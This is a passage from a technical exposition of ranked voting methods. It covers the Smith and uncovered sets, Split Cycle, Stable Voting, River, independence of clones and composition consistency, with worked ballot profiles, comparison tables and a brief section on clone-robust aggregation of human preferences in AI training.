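The drawback of electing the whole Smith set is that every cycle at the top ends in a tie, however much the margins differ. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Stable Voting*, analyze the ballots from the 2007 council election in the Govan ward of Glasgow, where three of the eleven candidates form the Smith set. Stephen Dornan beat John Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Allison Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method would both elect Dornan, but the Smith set method would make all three winners.

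Ties get larger as the number of candidates grows. The article *Split Cycle* estimates the average number of winners in a very large electorate where every ranking is equally likely. The Smith set contains an average of 4.68 candidates out of 10, and 22.94 out of 30. Real voters agree with one another more than this model assumes, so these figures likely overstate the size of ties in real elections.

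The Smith and Schwartz sets can include a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. Suppose three voters have the rankings a, a2, b, c; b, c, a, a2; and c, a, a2, b. Every voter ranks a2 directly below a, but a2 beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, so all four candidates tie for first place.

The uncovered set avoids this. One candidate covers another if every candidate who beats the first also beats the second. In the example a covers a2, and the uncovered set consists of a, b and c. Versions of this method differ only when there are exact ties. Donald Gillies's version, from 1959, excludes a candidate whom some rival both covers and beats. Peter Fishburn's, from 1977, excludes a candidate whom some rival covers without being covered in return.

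Gillies's version is independent of clones. A candidate x survives under it if, for every y who beats x, some z beats y but does not beat x. If a clone plays the part of z and withdraws, another clone can replace it. Fishburn's version fails, as six voters are enough to show:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | u, v, w, z |
| 1 | v, w, u, z |
| 1 | w, u, v, z |
| 1 | z, u, v, w |
| 1 | z, v, w, u |
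| 1 | z, w, u, v |

The clones u, v and w beat one another in a cycle by 4 to 2, and z ties with each of them. Nobody beats z, so z covers all the clones. Each clone loses to another clone that only ties with z, so no clone covers z. Fishburn's version therefore elects z alone. If w withdraws, nobody beats u any more, so u and z cover each other and both win. Under Gillies's version, all four win at first, and z and u win after w withdraws.

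A method that treats all voters and all candidates alike cannot be resolvable if it uses only which candidate wins each pairwise contest. It must declare a tie in every cycle of three, where each candidate has one win and one loss, and resolvability rules that out.

### Split Cycle

Split Cycle, which Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit proposed, finds the win with the smallest majority in every majority cycle, discards all these wins at once, and elects every candidate who has no remaining defeat. At least one such candidate always exists, because if every candidate had a remaining defeat, those defeats would include a cycle, and the method would have discarded the win with the smallest majority in that cycle.

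Under an equivalent definition of Split Cycle, candidate x defeats y if x's margin over y is greater than the strength of the strongest path from y back to x. The Schulze method compares the strongest paths in both directions, whereas Split Cycle compares the strongest path in one direction with the direct margin in the other. By the argument used for the Schulze method, the defeats between clones and outsiders do not depend on how many clones run. Defeats among the clones cannot form a cycle, so at least one clone is undefeated by the others.

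Holliday and Pacuit also wanted protection against spoilers who are not clones. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. Gore would probably have won the state without Nader in the race, but the two were surely not clones, because some voters would have ranked Bush between them. Instant-runoff voting passes the clone criterion but still allows spoilers. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, it elected Bob Kiss, although Andy Montroll beat every other candidate head to head. On the same ballots, Montroll would have won if Kurt Wright had not stood.

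They therefore define immunity to spoilers. Suppose a would win without b, and a majority prefers a to b. If b enters and does not win, a should still win. These six margins show how ranked pairs violates the condition:

| Majority | Margin |
|---|---|
| d over c | 11 |
| c over b | 9 |
| a over c | 7 |
| d over b | 5 |
| b over a | 3 |
| a over d | 1 |

(Any such table with all odd margins can come from some set of ballots.) Without c, the other three form a cycle whose weakest win is a's over d, so ranked pairs elects d. When c enters, ranked pairs skips b's win over a, because it has already ranked a above c and c above b. It then accepts a's win over d and elects a. Candidate c loses to d by 11 and does not win, but its entry makes d lose. The Schulze method elects d here, but *Split Cycle* gives a five-candidate example in which the Schulze method also violates the condition.

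Split Cycle elects both a and d. It also satisfies a stronger condition, stability for winners, under which a winner still wins if a candidate they beat enters the election. The new candidate does not change the existing margins, and any new cycles can only remove defeats.

That protection is why Split Cycle is not resolvable. In the table, d would win if c were not running, and d beats c, so d must win. Likewise, a would win if d were not running, and a beats d, so a must win too. If there were three times as many ballots of each kind, one more ballot could not change the order of the margins, so the tie would remain. Holliday and Pacuit prove that no resolvable method can satisfy stability for winners if, like most methods based on margins, it elects the candidate with the smallest loss in a cycle of three.

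In simulations with ten candidates and 5,001 voters who ranked them at random, Split Cycle chose more than one winner in about 20 percent of elections, compared with about 2 percent for the Schulze method and about half for the Smith set. But an extra ballot that ranks a Split Cycle winner first never makes that candidate lose, which can happen under ranked pairs and the Schulze method.

### Combining the Smith set with instant-runoff voting

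Instant-runoff voting with a check for a Condorcet winner fails the criterion, but it passes if the check is for the Smith set instead. Smith-IRV removes every candidate outside the Smith set and holds an instant runoff among the rest. Tideman's Alternative-Smith recalculates the Smith set before each elimination.

These hybrids pass because a Smith set that includes an outsider (a candidate who is not a clone) contains either all the clones or none of them. Suppose it contained an outsider and one clone but not a second clone. Every outsider in the set would beat the second clone, and therefore all the clones. Those outsiders would then beat everyone else, so the Smith set could not have included any clones. Once the Smith set is settled, the usual argument that instant-runoff voting passes applies.

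The hybrids also inherit the failure of monotonicity:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | a, b, c |
| 22 | a, c, b |
| 10 | b, a, c |
| 18 | b, c, a |
| 5 | c, a, b |
| 25 | c, b, a |

Here a beats c by 52 to 48, c beats b by 52 to 48, and b beats a by 53 to 47, so all three are in the Smith set. Candidate b has the fewest first places, 28, so it drops out and a beats c. If the five voters who rank the candidates c, a, b move a to the top, the cycle remains, but c now has the fewest first places, 25, so it drops out instead and b beats a.

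Nested runoff voting, the method from Freeman and colleagues that repeatedly eliminates the instant-runoff winner of the reversed ballots, is not monotonic either:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 32 | a, d, c, b |
| 23 | d, c, b, a |
| 22 | d, b, a, c |
| 20 | b, a, c, d |
| 3 | c, b, d, a |

On the reversed ballots, d drops out, then a, and b beats c by 58 to 42, so the method eliminates b. Then a wins because it beats both c and d. If the last three voters move a above d, c drops out first on the reversed ballots, then d, and a beats b by 68 to 32, so the method eliminates a immediately.

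### Stable Voting and River

Stable Voting, also by Holliday and Pacuit, picks one of the Split Cycle winners. It lists every ordered pair of candidates (x, y) by x's margin over y, from the largest to the most negative. It elects the first x on the list who is a Split Cycle winner and would win, by the same method, if y withdrew. In Govan, Dornan's 602-vote win over Flanagan comes first, but without Flanagan, Dornan would lose to Hunter. The next two pairs fail in the same way. The fourth pair is Dornan against Hunter, with a margin of −21. Without Hunter, Dornan beats Flanagan, so Dornan wins.

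Holliday and Pacuit prove that there is only one winner when no two margins are equal, but they give no theorem about clones. The criterion does hold if the only equal margins are those that clones make unavoidable. To see this, suppose that several clones replace one candidate c, and that the winning side stays the same in all smaller elections of this kind. When an outsider withdraws, the same side wins as before, and its margin over that outsider is unchanged. When one clone withdraws, a smaller copy of the original election remains, which the original winner's side wins, so these extra pairs can only help that side. If the winner had qualified through c's withdrawal, they now qualify through the withdrawal of any clone, with the same margin.

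The argument fails for other ties. Suppose three voters have the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each candidate beats one other by 1, so all three tie. If c2 is added immediately below c on every ballot, the first pair on the list is c over c2, with a margin of 3. Under the tie rule in Holliday and Pacuit's definition, c now wins alone because it is among the winners without c2, so adding an inferior copy of c turns a three-way tie into a win for c.

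Stable Voting also fails monotonicity, though far less often in simulations than instant-runoff voting or Smith-IRV. It is hard to compute too, because each withdrawal requires working out a new election. In 2021 its creators' program could comfortably handle about 20 candidates. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) shows that finding the winner is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

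A simpler version drops the requirement that x be a Split Cycle winner. Holliday and Pacuit conjectured that this made no difference when no margins were equal. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (Holliday, Mossé and colleagues, 2025) proved this for up to six candidates and found a counterexample with seven, with the help of a SAT solver. The argument about clones covers both versions.

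River, Jobst Heitzig's method, works like ranked pairs but accepts at most one defeat of each candidate. In the six-margin table, it accepts d over c and c over b, then skips the next two defeats because c and b already have one each. It accepts b over a and skips a over d, which would complete a cycle, so d wins. Holliday and colleagues note that River, like ranked pairs and the Schulze method, always chooses from the Split Cycle winners. That alone would not make River independent of clones, since a method could still choose among those winners in a way that rewards copies.

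River passes because its accepted defeats form trees, each with one undefeated candidate at the top. The method accepts x's win over y only if y heads a tree that does not contain x, so the count depends only on who heads each tree. Suppose several clones replace c. As long as c would have headed a tree, clones head the corresponding trees. When an outsider's tree would have absorbed c, it absorbs all the clones, because the deciding win has the same margin against each. Wins between clones only join trees that clones head. So if c would have won, one of the clones wins, and otherwise the same outsider wins, again provided that unrelated contests do not have equal margins.

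Under the same condition, River is monotonic. Raising the winner on a ballot moves the winner's wins earlier in the count and any losses later, which can only bring other candidates into the winner's tree sooner. River also has only one winner when all margins differ, because the method would use the contest between the heads of any two trees to join them.

### The methods compared

The table gives Tideman's results for the eight methods in his survey. "Barring ties" means the property holds if the only equal margins are those that clones make unavoidable. Ranked pairs and Stable Voting can fail the clone criterion when other margins are equal. "In the limit" means the share of profiles with several winners approaches zero as the number of voters grows, which is weaker than a guarantee that one ballot can always break a tie.

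Baldwin's method was not in the survey. It is resolvable, because adding a ballot that lists the candidates in reverse order of elimination settles every tie as required. It is not monotonic, because a candidate can lose by gaining support. Suppose a beats b by 10, b beats c by 12 and c beats a by 8. The method eliminates c, whose margins have the lowest total, −4, and a wins. If four voters who rank b just above a swap the two, b's total falls from 2 to −6. The method then eliminates b, and c beats a and wins.

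The table leaves out Dodgson's original rule, the method from *BallotRank*, and the patched versions of minimax and instant-runoff voting, all of which fail the clone criterion.

| Method | Independent of clones | Monotonic | Resolvable | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | yes | yes | yes | margins |
| Ranked pairs, every order of ties | barring ties | yes | yes | margins |
| River | barring ties | barring ties | in the limit | margins |
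| Stable Voting | barring ties | no | in the limit | margins |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | no | margins |
| Smith set | yes | yes | no | who beats whom |
| Schwartz set | yes | yes | no | who beats whom |
| Uncovered set (Gillies) | yes | yes | no | who beats whom |
| Uncovered set (Fishburn) | no | yes | no | who beats whom |
| Smith-IRV, Alternative-Smith | yes | no | in the limit | full rankings |
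| Nested runoff voting | yes | no | in the limit | full rankings |
| Minimax | no | yes | yes | margins |
| Young | no | yes | yes | full rankings |
| Black | no | yes | yes | margins |
| Kemeny | no | yes | yes | margins |
| Simplified Dodgson | no | yes | yes | margins |
| Copeland | no | yes | no | who beats whom |
| Nanson | no | no | yes | margins |
| Baldwin | no | no | yes | margins |

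## What pairwise totals can and cannot show about clones

Tideman defined clones by how each voter ranks the candidates, but ranked pairs, the Schulze method and most of the other methods in the last table use only margins. Because a margin totals votes across all ballots, two candidates can have the same margins as a pair of clones even if some voters rank an outsider between them. A margin-based method that is independent of clones must treat these candidates as clones too.

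### Clones, equal margins and components

Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, x, b; b, x, a; and a, b, x. Both a and b beat x by 2 to 1. The candidates a and b are not clones, because two of the three voters rank x between them. Those two ballots are opposites and cancel out in every pairwise contest, so the margins are the same as if only the third voter had voted.

A group of candidates has equal outside margins if all its members have the same margin against each candidate outside the group. Clones always have equal outside margins, but a and b have them in this profile without being clones.

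The totals do not show which candidates are the clones either. Here b and x are clones because a is first or last on every ballot. If the ballots were b, a, x; a, b, x; and x, a, b, the totals would be the same, but the clones would be a and b.

Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier defined a looser kind of similarity in 1996. They studied tournaments, which are tables that record who beats whom but not by how much, and which contain no exact ties. A component of a tournament is a group whose members all beat the same outsiders and lose to the same outsiders. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* illustrates the idea with the ballots b, c, a, d; a, d, c, b; and a, b, c, d, which give these results:

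| Contest | Score |
|---|---|
| a over b | 2 to 1 |
| a over c | 2 to 1 |
| a over d | 3 to 0 |
| b over c | 2 to 1 |
| b over d | 2 to 1 |
| c over d | 2 to 1 |

Both a and b beat c and d, so they form a component, but their outside margins differ because a beats d by 3 and b beats d by 1. The article mistakenly names a and c as the component, even though a beats b and c loses to b. Candidates b and c both lose to a by 1 and beat d by 1, and they are true clones because they are next to each other on all three ballots.

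This election has no majority cycle. In any election without one, every set of consecutive candidates in the majority order is a component, however little they have in common. Belonging to the same component is therefore weak evidence that candidates are similar.

Laffond, Lainé and Laslier also defined components for a list of ballots, requiring a group to be a component of every voter's ranking. The components of a single ranking are the groups of candidates in consecutive places, so this matches Tideman's definition of clones, which they apparently did not know. Some later writers described components as looser than clones, but that is true only of the tournament version.

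### Turning equal margins into clones

The first 27-voter profile, on which minimax elects z, shows why a margin-based method cannot protect clones without treating some other candidates the same way. The clones w, x and y each beat z by 3. Suppose one voter changes the ranking w, x, y, z to w, z, x, y, and another changes z, x, y, w to x, y, z, w. Candidates x and y each lose a vote against z on the first ballot and regain it on the second, and no other contest changes. A margin-based method must therefore give the same result as before, even though w, x and y are no longer clones, because z now ranks between them on both ballots.

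The margins are unchanged, so minimax still elects z, and it still elects x if w withdraws. But the profile no longer contains any clones, so this no longer violates the criterion. A margin-based method that gives the right result on the original ballots must give the same result on the altered ones.

The same holds for every margin matrix in which some group has equal outside margins. To prove this, we first need ballots that produce the matrix. David McGarvey showed in 1953 how to make one candidate, p, beat another, q, without affecting any other contest. One ballot ranks p first, q second and then the others in any order. A second ballot ranks the others in the reverse order, followed by p and then q. Both ballots rank p above q, and they disagree about every other pair. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, credits McGarvey with proving that some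 set of ballots produces any given pattern of wins, and Debord (1987) with extending the result to margins.

Each of McGarvey's pairs of ballots adds 2 to p's margin over q, so enough pairs will produce any matrix of even margins. Adding pairs to a single starting ballot can produce any matrix of odd margins. When every voter ranks every candidate strictly, every margin has the same parity as the number of voters, so a matrix cannot contain both odd and even margins.

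Now suppose that a and b have equal outside margins. Moving b next to a on every ballot, without changing which of the two is higher, makes them clones and leaves the margin matrix the same. The contest between a and b and the contests among the outsiders keep their scores. Against each outsider, b now gets the same votes as a, and since their margins were already equal, b's margin does not change. In the three-voter example, the ballots become a, b, x; x, b, a; and a, b, x, and each contest still ends 2 to 1. The same method works for a larger group if all the members are moved next to one of them and keep their order on each ballot.

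If b then withdraws, the original and rearranged ballots still have the same margin matrix. A method that is independent of clones must keep the same side winning on the rearranged ballots, and if it is margin-based, it must do so on the original ballots too. For margin-based methods, independence of clones is therefore equivalent to a condition on the matrix alone, namely that deleting one member of a group with equal outside margins never changes which side wins.

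Some people may think this goes too far. Tideman's reason for grouping clones was that voters might see them at the same point, which is not plausible when many voters rank an outsider between them. Two candidates at opposite ends of the political spectrum can have equal margins against a moderate simply because their supporters are equally numerous. But anyone who wants a method to protect only true clones has to give up some principle that makes a method margin-based. Holliday cites a 2025 theorem by Ding and colleagues that identifies three such principles for ballots on which voters may leave candidates unranked:

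- Adding two exactly opposite ballots does not change the result.
- If a voter swaps two neighbouring candidates, the effect is the same whichever voter does it.
- If two voters who left the same candidates unranked now rank them in opposite orders, the result does not change.

The extra protection matters mainly in small groups. If three voters rank a, b and x at random, the chance that a and b are clones is 8 in 27, and the chance that they have equal margins against x without being clones is 3 in 27. With 100 random voters, a and b have equal margins against x about 7 percent of the time, but the chance that they are clones is about one in 400 quadrillion. The margins have to match against every outsider, so this rarely happens by accident in a large election with many candidates.

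Methods that use full rankings can protect clones without protecting every group with equal outside margins. Smith-IRV, which holds an instant runoff within the Smith set, is one example. Take these 20 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, x, y |
| 3 | a, b, y, x |
| 1 | x, a, b, y |
| 2 | x, a, y, b |
| 6 | x, y, a, b |
| 2 | b, y, a, x |
| 4 | y, a, b, x |

Both a and b beat x by 11 to 9 and lose to y by 12 to 8, while x beats y by 11 to 9, so all four candidates are in the Smith set. Candidate b has only two first places and drops out, then a drops out, and x beats y. If a withdraws, y drops out first and b beats x. Removing a changes the winner from x to b, but a and b are not clones, because four voters rank y between them. No margin-based method that passes the criterion could change its winner in this way.

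### Methods that ignore the size of majorities

A method that uses only who beats whom must protect even more groups. McGarvey's ballots can produce any tournament with a margin of 2 in every contest, so the members of a component have equal margins against each outside candidate. Moving them together on each ballot makes them clones. Laffond, Lainé and Laslier proved that every tournament can be produced by ballots on which its components are clones. When there are no exact ties, any such method that is independent of clones must therefore protect every component, as the Smith set and the uncovered set do.

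Ranked pairs and the Schulze method use the size of the margins, and they do not protect every component. Suppose the margins are:

| Majority | Margin |
|---|---|
| a over b | 12 |
| a over x | 10 |
| x over y | 6 |
| y over a | 4 |
| y over b | 4 |
| b over x | 2 |

Both a and b beat x and lose to y, so they form a component. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect a, but if a withdraws, they elect x. The change seems reasonable, because a does much better against x than b does, and b's narrow win over x is the weakest in the remaining cycle.

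### Why larger majorities come first

Tideman noticed that ranked pairs will override any number of smaller majorities to keep one larger majority, and that minimax behaves similarly. He called this a "lexicographic preference", because the first letter outweighs all the later ones when a dictionary orders words. He admitted that this might seem inappropriate. It is not obvious why a majority of 1,000 should outweigh ten majorities of 999. But he thought a method had to work this way to be independent of clones while using only the margin matrix.

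Adding a clone of a candidate copies that candidate's majorities against everyone outside the clone set. This is how Kemeny's method failed on the 48-voter profile. With both pairs of clones on the ballot, a ranking that puts v's side first contradicts four wins of 14 instead of one. If a method lets enough small majorities outweigh a large one, somebody can supply the small ones by nominating clones. A method that uses only pairwise totals cannot discount the copies, because unrelated candidates could have produced the same totals.

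Counting wins creates a similar problem. Holliday proposes a method for four-candidate general elections like Alaska's that elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaks ties by smallest loss. Holliday values the method mainly because voters can easily understand it. In the 48-voter profile, v beats x by 18, x beats y by 16, and y beats v by 14. If only these three run, each has one win, and v wins because it has the smallest loss. If z, the clone of y, also runs, x beats both clones and y beats v and z, so x and y tie with two wins each. Then y wins, because its loss of 16 is smaller than x's loss of 18.

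Tideman said only that the lexicographic property "seems to be required", and there are exceptions. One is the Smith set, which ignores the size of majorities but often leaves a tie. One could also search the margin matrix for groups of candidates who all have the same margin against each candidate outside the group, merge each group into one candidate, and then apply Kemeny's method. With some care over overlapping groups, this would pass the criterion, but it would have the abrupt changes that led Tideman to reject searching the ballots for clones.

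A more interesting exception is the maximal lottery, which gives each candidate a chance of winning. Two lotteries are compared by drawing one candidate from each and averaging the margin between them over all possible draws. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or more. Suppose that a beats b by 10, b beats c by 8, and c beats a by 6. Each candidate's chance is then proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 8/24 for a, 6/24 for b and 10/24 for c. If c2 enters and every voter ranks it just below c, c2 has no chance and the other chances stay the same. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact clones. The chances depend on the sizes of the margins, not just their order, so the largest majority has no absolute priority. But few electorates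 would accept a lottery whenever there is a cycle, especially one that gives c the best chance when ranked pairs, the Schulze method and minimax would all elect a.

Tideman's remark does hold for the methods in the last table that use margins, pass the criterion at least barring ties, and normally produce one winner. Ranked pairs, the Schulze method, River and Stable Voting depend only on the order of the margins, so doubling the largest margin, for example, would not change the result. All four choose from the Split Cycle winners, whom Döring and colleagues describe as "immune" to majority complaints. If a majority prefers a rival to the winner, a chain of majorities at least as large always leads from the winner back to that rival. The winner can answer each complaint separately, so it doesn't matter how many clones of a rival produce the same complaint.

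### What an outsider can check

An election office might publish only the score of each head-to-head contest, and not the ballots. One reason is that with many candidates, there are so many possible rankings that a voter could use an unusual one to prove to a vote buyer how they voted. Ten candidates produce only 45 contests but 3,628,800 complete rankings.

If the method is margin-based, anybody can work out the winner from the 45 pairwise scores. Local offices can count separately and add their tables together. Outsiders can cross out one candidate's row and column and find who would have won without that candidate, assuming that voters would have ranked the others in the same order. None of this is generally possible for instant-runoff voting or Smith-IRV, because the scores do not show who was first on each ballot.

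Pairwise totals can show that two candidates were not clones. If every voter ranks every candidate, a voter who does not rank x between a and b supports either both of them against x or neither. So if a gets more votes against x than b does, the difference must come from voters with the order a, x, b. In the component example, a got one more vote against d than b did, so at least one voter must have ranked d between them, and one did.

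A similar calculation works when voters leave some candidates unranked. In the Govan council election, Dornan beat Flanagan by 602 votes, and Hunter lost to Flanagan by 86. These margins differ by 688, and each voter can add at most 2 to the difference, so at least 344 voters ranked Flanagan between Dornan and Hunter or level with one of them.

Equal scores for a and b against x usually do not show whether a and b are clones. As many voters must have the order a, x, b as have the order b, x, a, but that number could be zero or in the hundreds. The exception is when every voter prefers a to b. Nobody then has the order b, x, a, so nobody has the order a, x, b either. In that case, if a and b have equal scores against every other candidate, they must be clones. In the Borda example, a beats both b and b2 by 62 to 38, and b beats b2 by 100 to 0, so the scores alone identify b2 as a clone of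 b. When voters rank all the candidates, this way of exploiting the Borda count always shows in the totals.

Suppose a losing party complains that the winning side ran several clones. If the election used the Schulze method, the party can use the published pairwise totals to check that the alleged clones didn't change which side won, even if it can't tell whether they were clones.

### Comparing answers from AI systems

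Developers of AI chatbots often ask people which of two answers to the same question they prefer, fit a scoring model to these comparisons, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people disagree, the standard way of fitting the scores ranks answers by their Borda count. Near-copies of an answer can therefore change how the others rank, and such copies are common because chatbots often rephrase the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) requires that adding a near-duplicate should barely change any answer's score, and proves that the standard method fails this test. Since comparisons alone do not reliably identify duplicates, the paper proposes a method that measures how similar the texts are and gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. It proves that this method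 passes the test if people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers. In a small demonstration, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly affected the scores under the weighted one. The demonstration used one question and no human judges, so it does not show how often duplicates distort real training. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee also depends on the chosen measure of similarity, so developers still have to decide which answers count as close.

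## Which clone wins, and whether a candidate gains by withdrawing

Independence of clones constrains whether the winner comes from a set of clones, but not which clone wins. Composition consistency also requires the best clone in the winning set to win. Laffond, Lainé and Laslier introduced it in the 1996 article in which they defined components.

### Counting in two stages

Composition consistency compares an ordinary count with a count in two stages. We divide the candidates into clone sets that do not overlap, treating a candidate without clones as a set of one. In the first stage, we merge each set into a single candidate and run the method. In the second, we run it again among the members of the winning set, with all the voters taking part. If several sets tie, we run the second stage in each of them. A method is composition consistent if it treats all candidates alike and the two counts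 always have the same winners, however we divide the candidates into clone sets.

In the earlier profile, 52 voters rank x, y, z and 48 rank z, x, y. The merged pair beats z by 52 to 48, and x then beats y by 100 to 0, so x must win under any method that follows the majority between two candidates. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) illustrates the idea with projects that come in several versions. Voters choosing among all versions of all projects at once should end up with the best version of the best project, just as if they had chosen the project first and the version afterwards.

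Every composition-consistent method is independent of clones. Suppose one member of a clone set withdraws. Merging the set into one candidate gives the same ballots before and after the withdrawal, apart from the merged candidate's name, so the first stage of the two-stage count has the same result. The set therefore wins after the withdrawal if and only if it won before, and the same is true of each outsider. This also holds for the ordinary count, because it always agrees with the two-stage count under a composition-consistent method.

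The reverse is false, as *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* shows with 12 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

The clones are a1 and a2. Under instant-runoff voting, a2 is eliminated first with two first places, which leaves a1 with five, b with four and c with three. Then c is eliminated and a1 beats b by 8 to 4. In the two-stage count the merged pair also beats b by 8 to 4, but a2 then beats a1 by 9 to 3 and wins. Smith-IRV and Alternative-Smith fail on the same ballots. The pair beats b, b beats c and c beats the pair, so all four candidates are in the Smith set and the runoff again elects a1.

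Whether a2 is the better choice depends on whose opinion should count. The five voters who put the pair first prefer a1 by 3 to 2, while the other seven all prefer a2. If the two clones belonged to one party and only its supporters voted in its primary, the party would nominate a1. Under composition consistency, the whole electorate chooses between the clones, including people who would rather elect somebody else. That seems right for electing someone who will represent everybody, but a party might disagree.

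### A tie between unequal clones

The Schulze method and Split Cycle also fail, though less badly. The same article uses these 15 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 5 | c, a2, a1, b |
| 2 | b, c, a1, a2 |
| 2 | b, c, a2, a1 |

Here a1 and a2 are clones again. Each beats b by 7, b beats c by 5, and c beats each clone by 3. a1 beats a2 by 1 (8 votes to 7). In the two-stage count, the merged pair wins the first stage because its loss to c is the smallest defeat in the cycle, and a1 then wins the second.

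The Schulze method elects both clones. The strongest path from a1 to a2 is a1, b, c, a2, with strength 3, while the direct path has strength 1. The path a2, b, c, a1 also has strength 3, so neither clone beats the other on path strength. Split Cycle also elects both, because it discards a1's win over a2, which is the smallest majority in the cycle a1, a2, b, c.

Any two clones have such a path in each direction if they are in a majority cycle with outsiders. The two paths are equally strong because the clones have the same margins against every outsider. One clone's direct win over the other counts only if its margin is larger than the strength of these paths. If a1 led a2 by 5 instead of 1, both methods would elect a1 alone.

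Paths through outsiders can cancel a small win between clones but cannot reverse it. When a clone set wins under either method, the winners therefore include every clone who would win a contest among the clones alone, and may include others. Instant-runoff voting, by contrast, left a2 out in the 12-voter profile. The tie between a1 and a2 still has to be broken. Electing a randomly drawn voter's favourite would give a2 a 7 in 15 chance, while a second Schulze count between the tied candidates would, in this case, elect a1.

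Ranked pairs needs no second count:

| Margin | Majority | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | a1 and a2 over b | accept both |
| 5 | b over c | accept |
| 3 | c over a1 and a2 | skip both |
| 1 | a1 over a2 | accept |

The method has skipped both of c's wins, so no accepted chain leads back to either clone, and it accepts a1's win over a2. The order in which it takes the tied majorities makes no difference here.

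The order does matter for River, which accepts at most one defeat per candidate. If River takes a1's win over b first, it skips a2's win over b, and the accepted defeats form a chain from a1 through b to c. It then skips c's win over a1, which would complete a cycle, but it can accept c's win over a2, so a1 wins. If it takes a2's win over b first, the clones swap roles and a2 wins, even though more voters prefer a1 to a2.

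### Which methods pass

| Method | Composition consistent |
|---|---|
| Ranked pairs, one voter's ballot breaks ties | yes |
| Ranked pairs, union over all voters' ballots | no |
| Ranked pairs, every order of ties | no |
| Schulze, Split Cycle, River | no |
| Smith set, Schwartz set | no |
| Uncovered set (Gillies) | yes |
| Instant-runoff voting, Smith-IRV, Alternative-Smith | no |
| Nested runoff voting | no |
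| Nested runoff voting, one voter's ballot breaks ties | yes |

The Smith set can fail even when all voters rank the clones in the same order. In the earlier three-voter example, everybody ranks a2 directly below a. The Smith set includes a2, but the two-stage count eliminates a2. Gillies's version of the uncovered set correctly leaves a2 out, but like the Smith set it produces a tie whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

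The proof for ranked pairs with ties ordered by one voter's ballot uses stacks, the rankings in which a chain of majorities supports every placement. This version of the method always ranks clones together. If it ranks one clone above another, the supporting chain can pass only through other clones, because no outsider is ranked between them. The chain remains when all the outsiders are removed, so the clones would finish in the same order if they ran alone. The chains between clone sets also remain after merging. Once the voter's ballot has fixed the order of ties, only one stack exists, so the two counts must agree.

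Nested runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate who would win an instant runoff on the reversed ballots. Instant-runoff voting is independent of clones, so if one voter's ballot breaks ties, each eliminated candidate comes from the clone set that would be eliminated if each set were merged into a single candidate. The method therefore eliminates every member of one set before any member of the next, and the count among the last set's members proceeds as if nobody else had run.

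The union over all voters' ballots fails because of exact ties. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c and a second ranks c, b, a. The first voter's ballot makes a win and the second's makes c win, so the union is a and c. But a and b are clones, and if we merge them, the pair ties with c and then a ties with b, so all three win. Candidate b gets in only because the first voter's ballot can break the first tie and the second voter's ballot the second. Leaving b out seems just as reasonable, so this failure is not a strong argument against the union.

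The same two voters show that no anonymous method can be composition consistent if it produces rankings of all the candidates instead of only winners. Such a method must treat both voters and all candidates alike, so it has to leave each tie open. Merging a and b gives the possible rankings abc, bac, cab and cba, while merging b and c gives abc, acb, bca and cba. Composition consistency requires both lists to equal the result of the ordinary count, which is impossible because they differ.

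The contradiction requires an exact tie between the two orders, which cannot happen with an odd number of voters who rank all the candidates without ties. So the theorem rules out a perfect rule for ties in rankings, but is much less relevant to large elections. It also does not rule out anonymous methods that select only winners, and there is a general way to construct them.

### Repairing a method with a tree of clones

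The article shows how to modify any method that treats candidates alike so that it becomes composition consistent. The modified method arranges the clone sets of a profile in a tree, with all the candidates at the top and single candidates at the ends of the branches. For the 15 voters above, the top divides into b, c and the pair of clones, and the pair divides into a1 and a2.

The tree needs a second kind of branching point when clone sets overlap. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c, d and another ranks d, c, a, b. The clone sets are {a, b}, {c, d} and {a, b, c}, and the last two overlap. The top of the tree divides into three branches, {a, b}, c and d, in that order. The first voter ranks the branches in this order and the second ranks them in reverse, so any neighbouring branches together form a clone set.

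The count starts at the top of the tree. At an ordinary branching point, it treats each branch as one candidate, runs the method and moves to the winning branch, or to all the winners if they tie. At an ordered branching point, it needs to compare only two neighbouring branches, because everyone who prefers the first branch to the second also prefers it to all the others. It then moves to the branch at one end or the other, or to all the branches if the voters are evenly split. It stops when it reaches single candidates. With the Schulze method and the 15 voters, it first chooses the pair and then a1.

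The repair changes nothing if there are no clones or if the method was already composition consistent. It preserves anonymity and Condorcet consistency, and a method that always has a single winner still has one. It also makes a slow method faster when there are many clones. With 30 candidates in six separate clone sets of five, the repaired method never has to count more than six candidates at once. This helps the version of ranked pairs that tries every order of ties. In the nine-voter profile that refuted Tideman's conjecture, the repaired version elects b, c, e and f, and the clone b′ no longer brings a into the tie.

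Tideman objected that if clones are identified before the count, one ballot can change the result abruptly. This objection still applies to the repaired methods, and it means they are no longer monotonic. Suppose that one of the six voters who rank a1, a2, b, c had ranked a1, b, a2, c instead. There are then no clones, so the repaired Schulze method works like the ordinary one, and a1 and a2 tie for first place. If the voter now moves a2 above b, a1 and a2 become clones and a1 wins alone, so a2 loses its share of first place because a voter ranked it higher.

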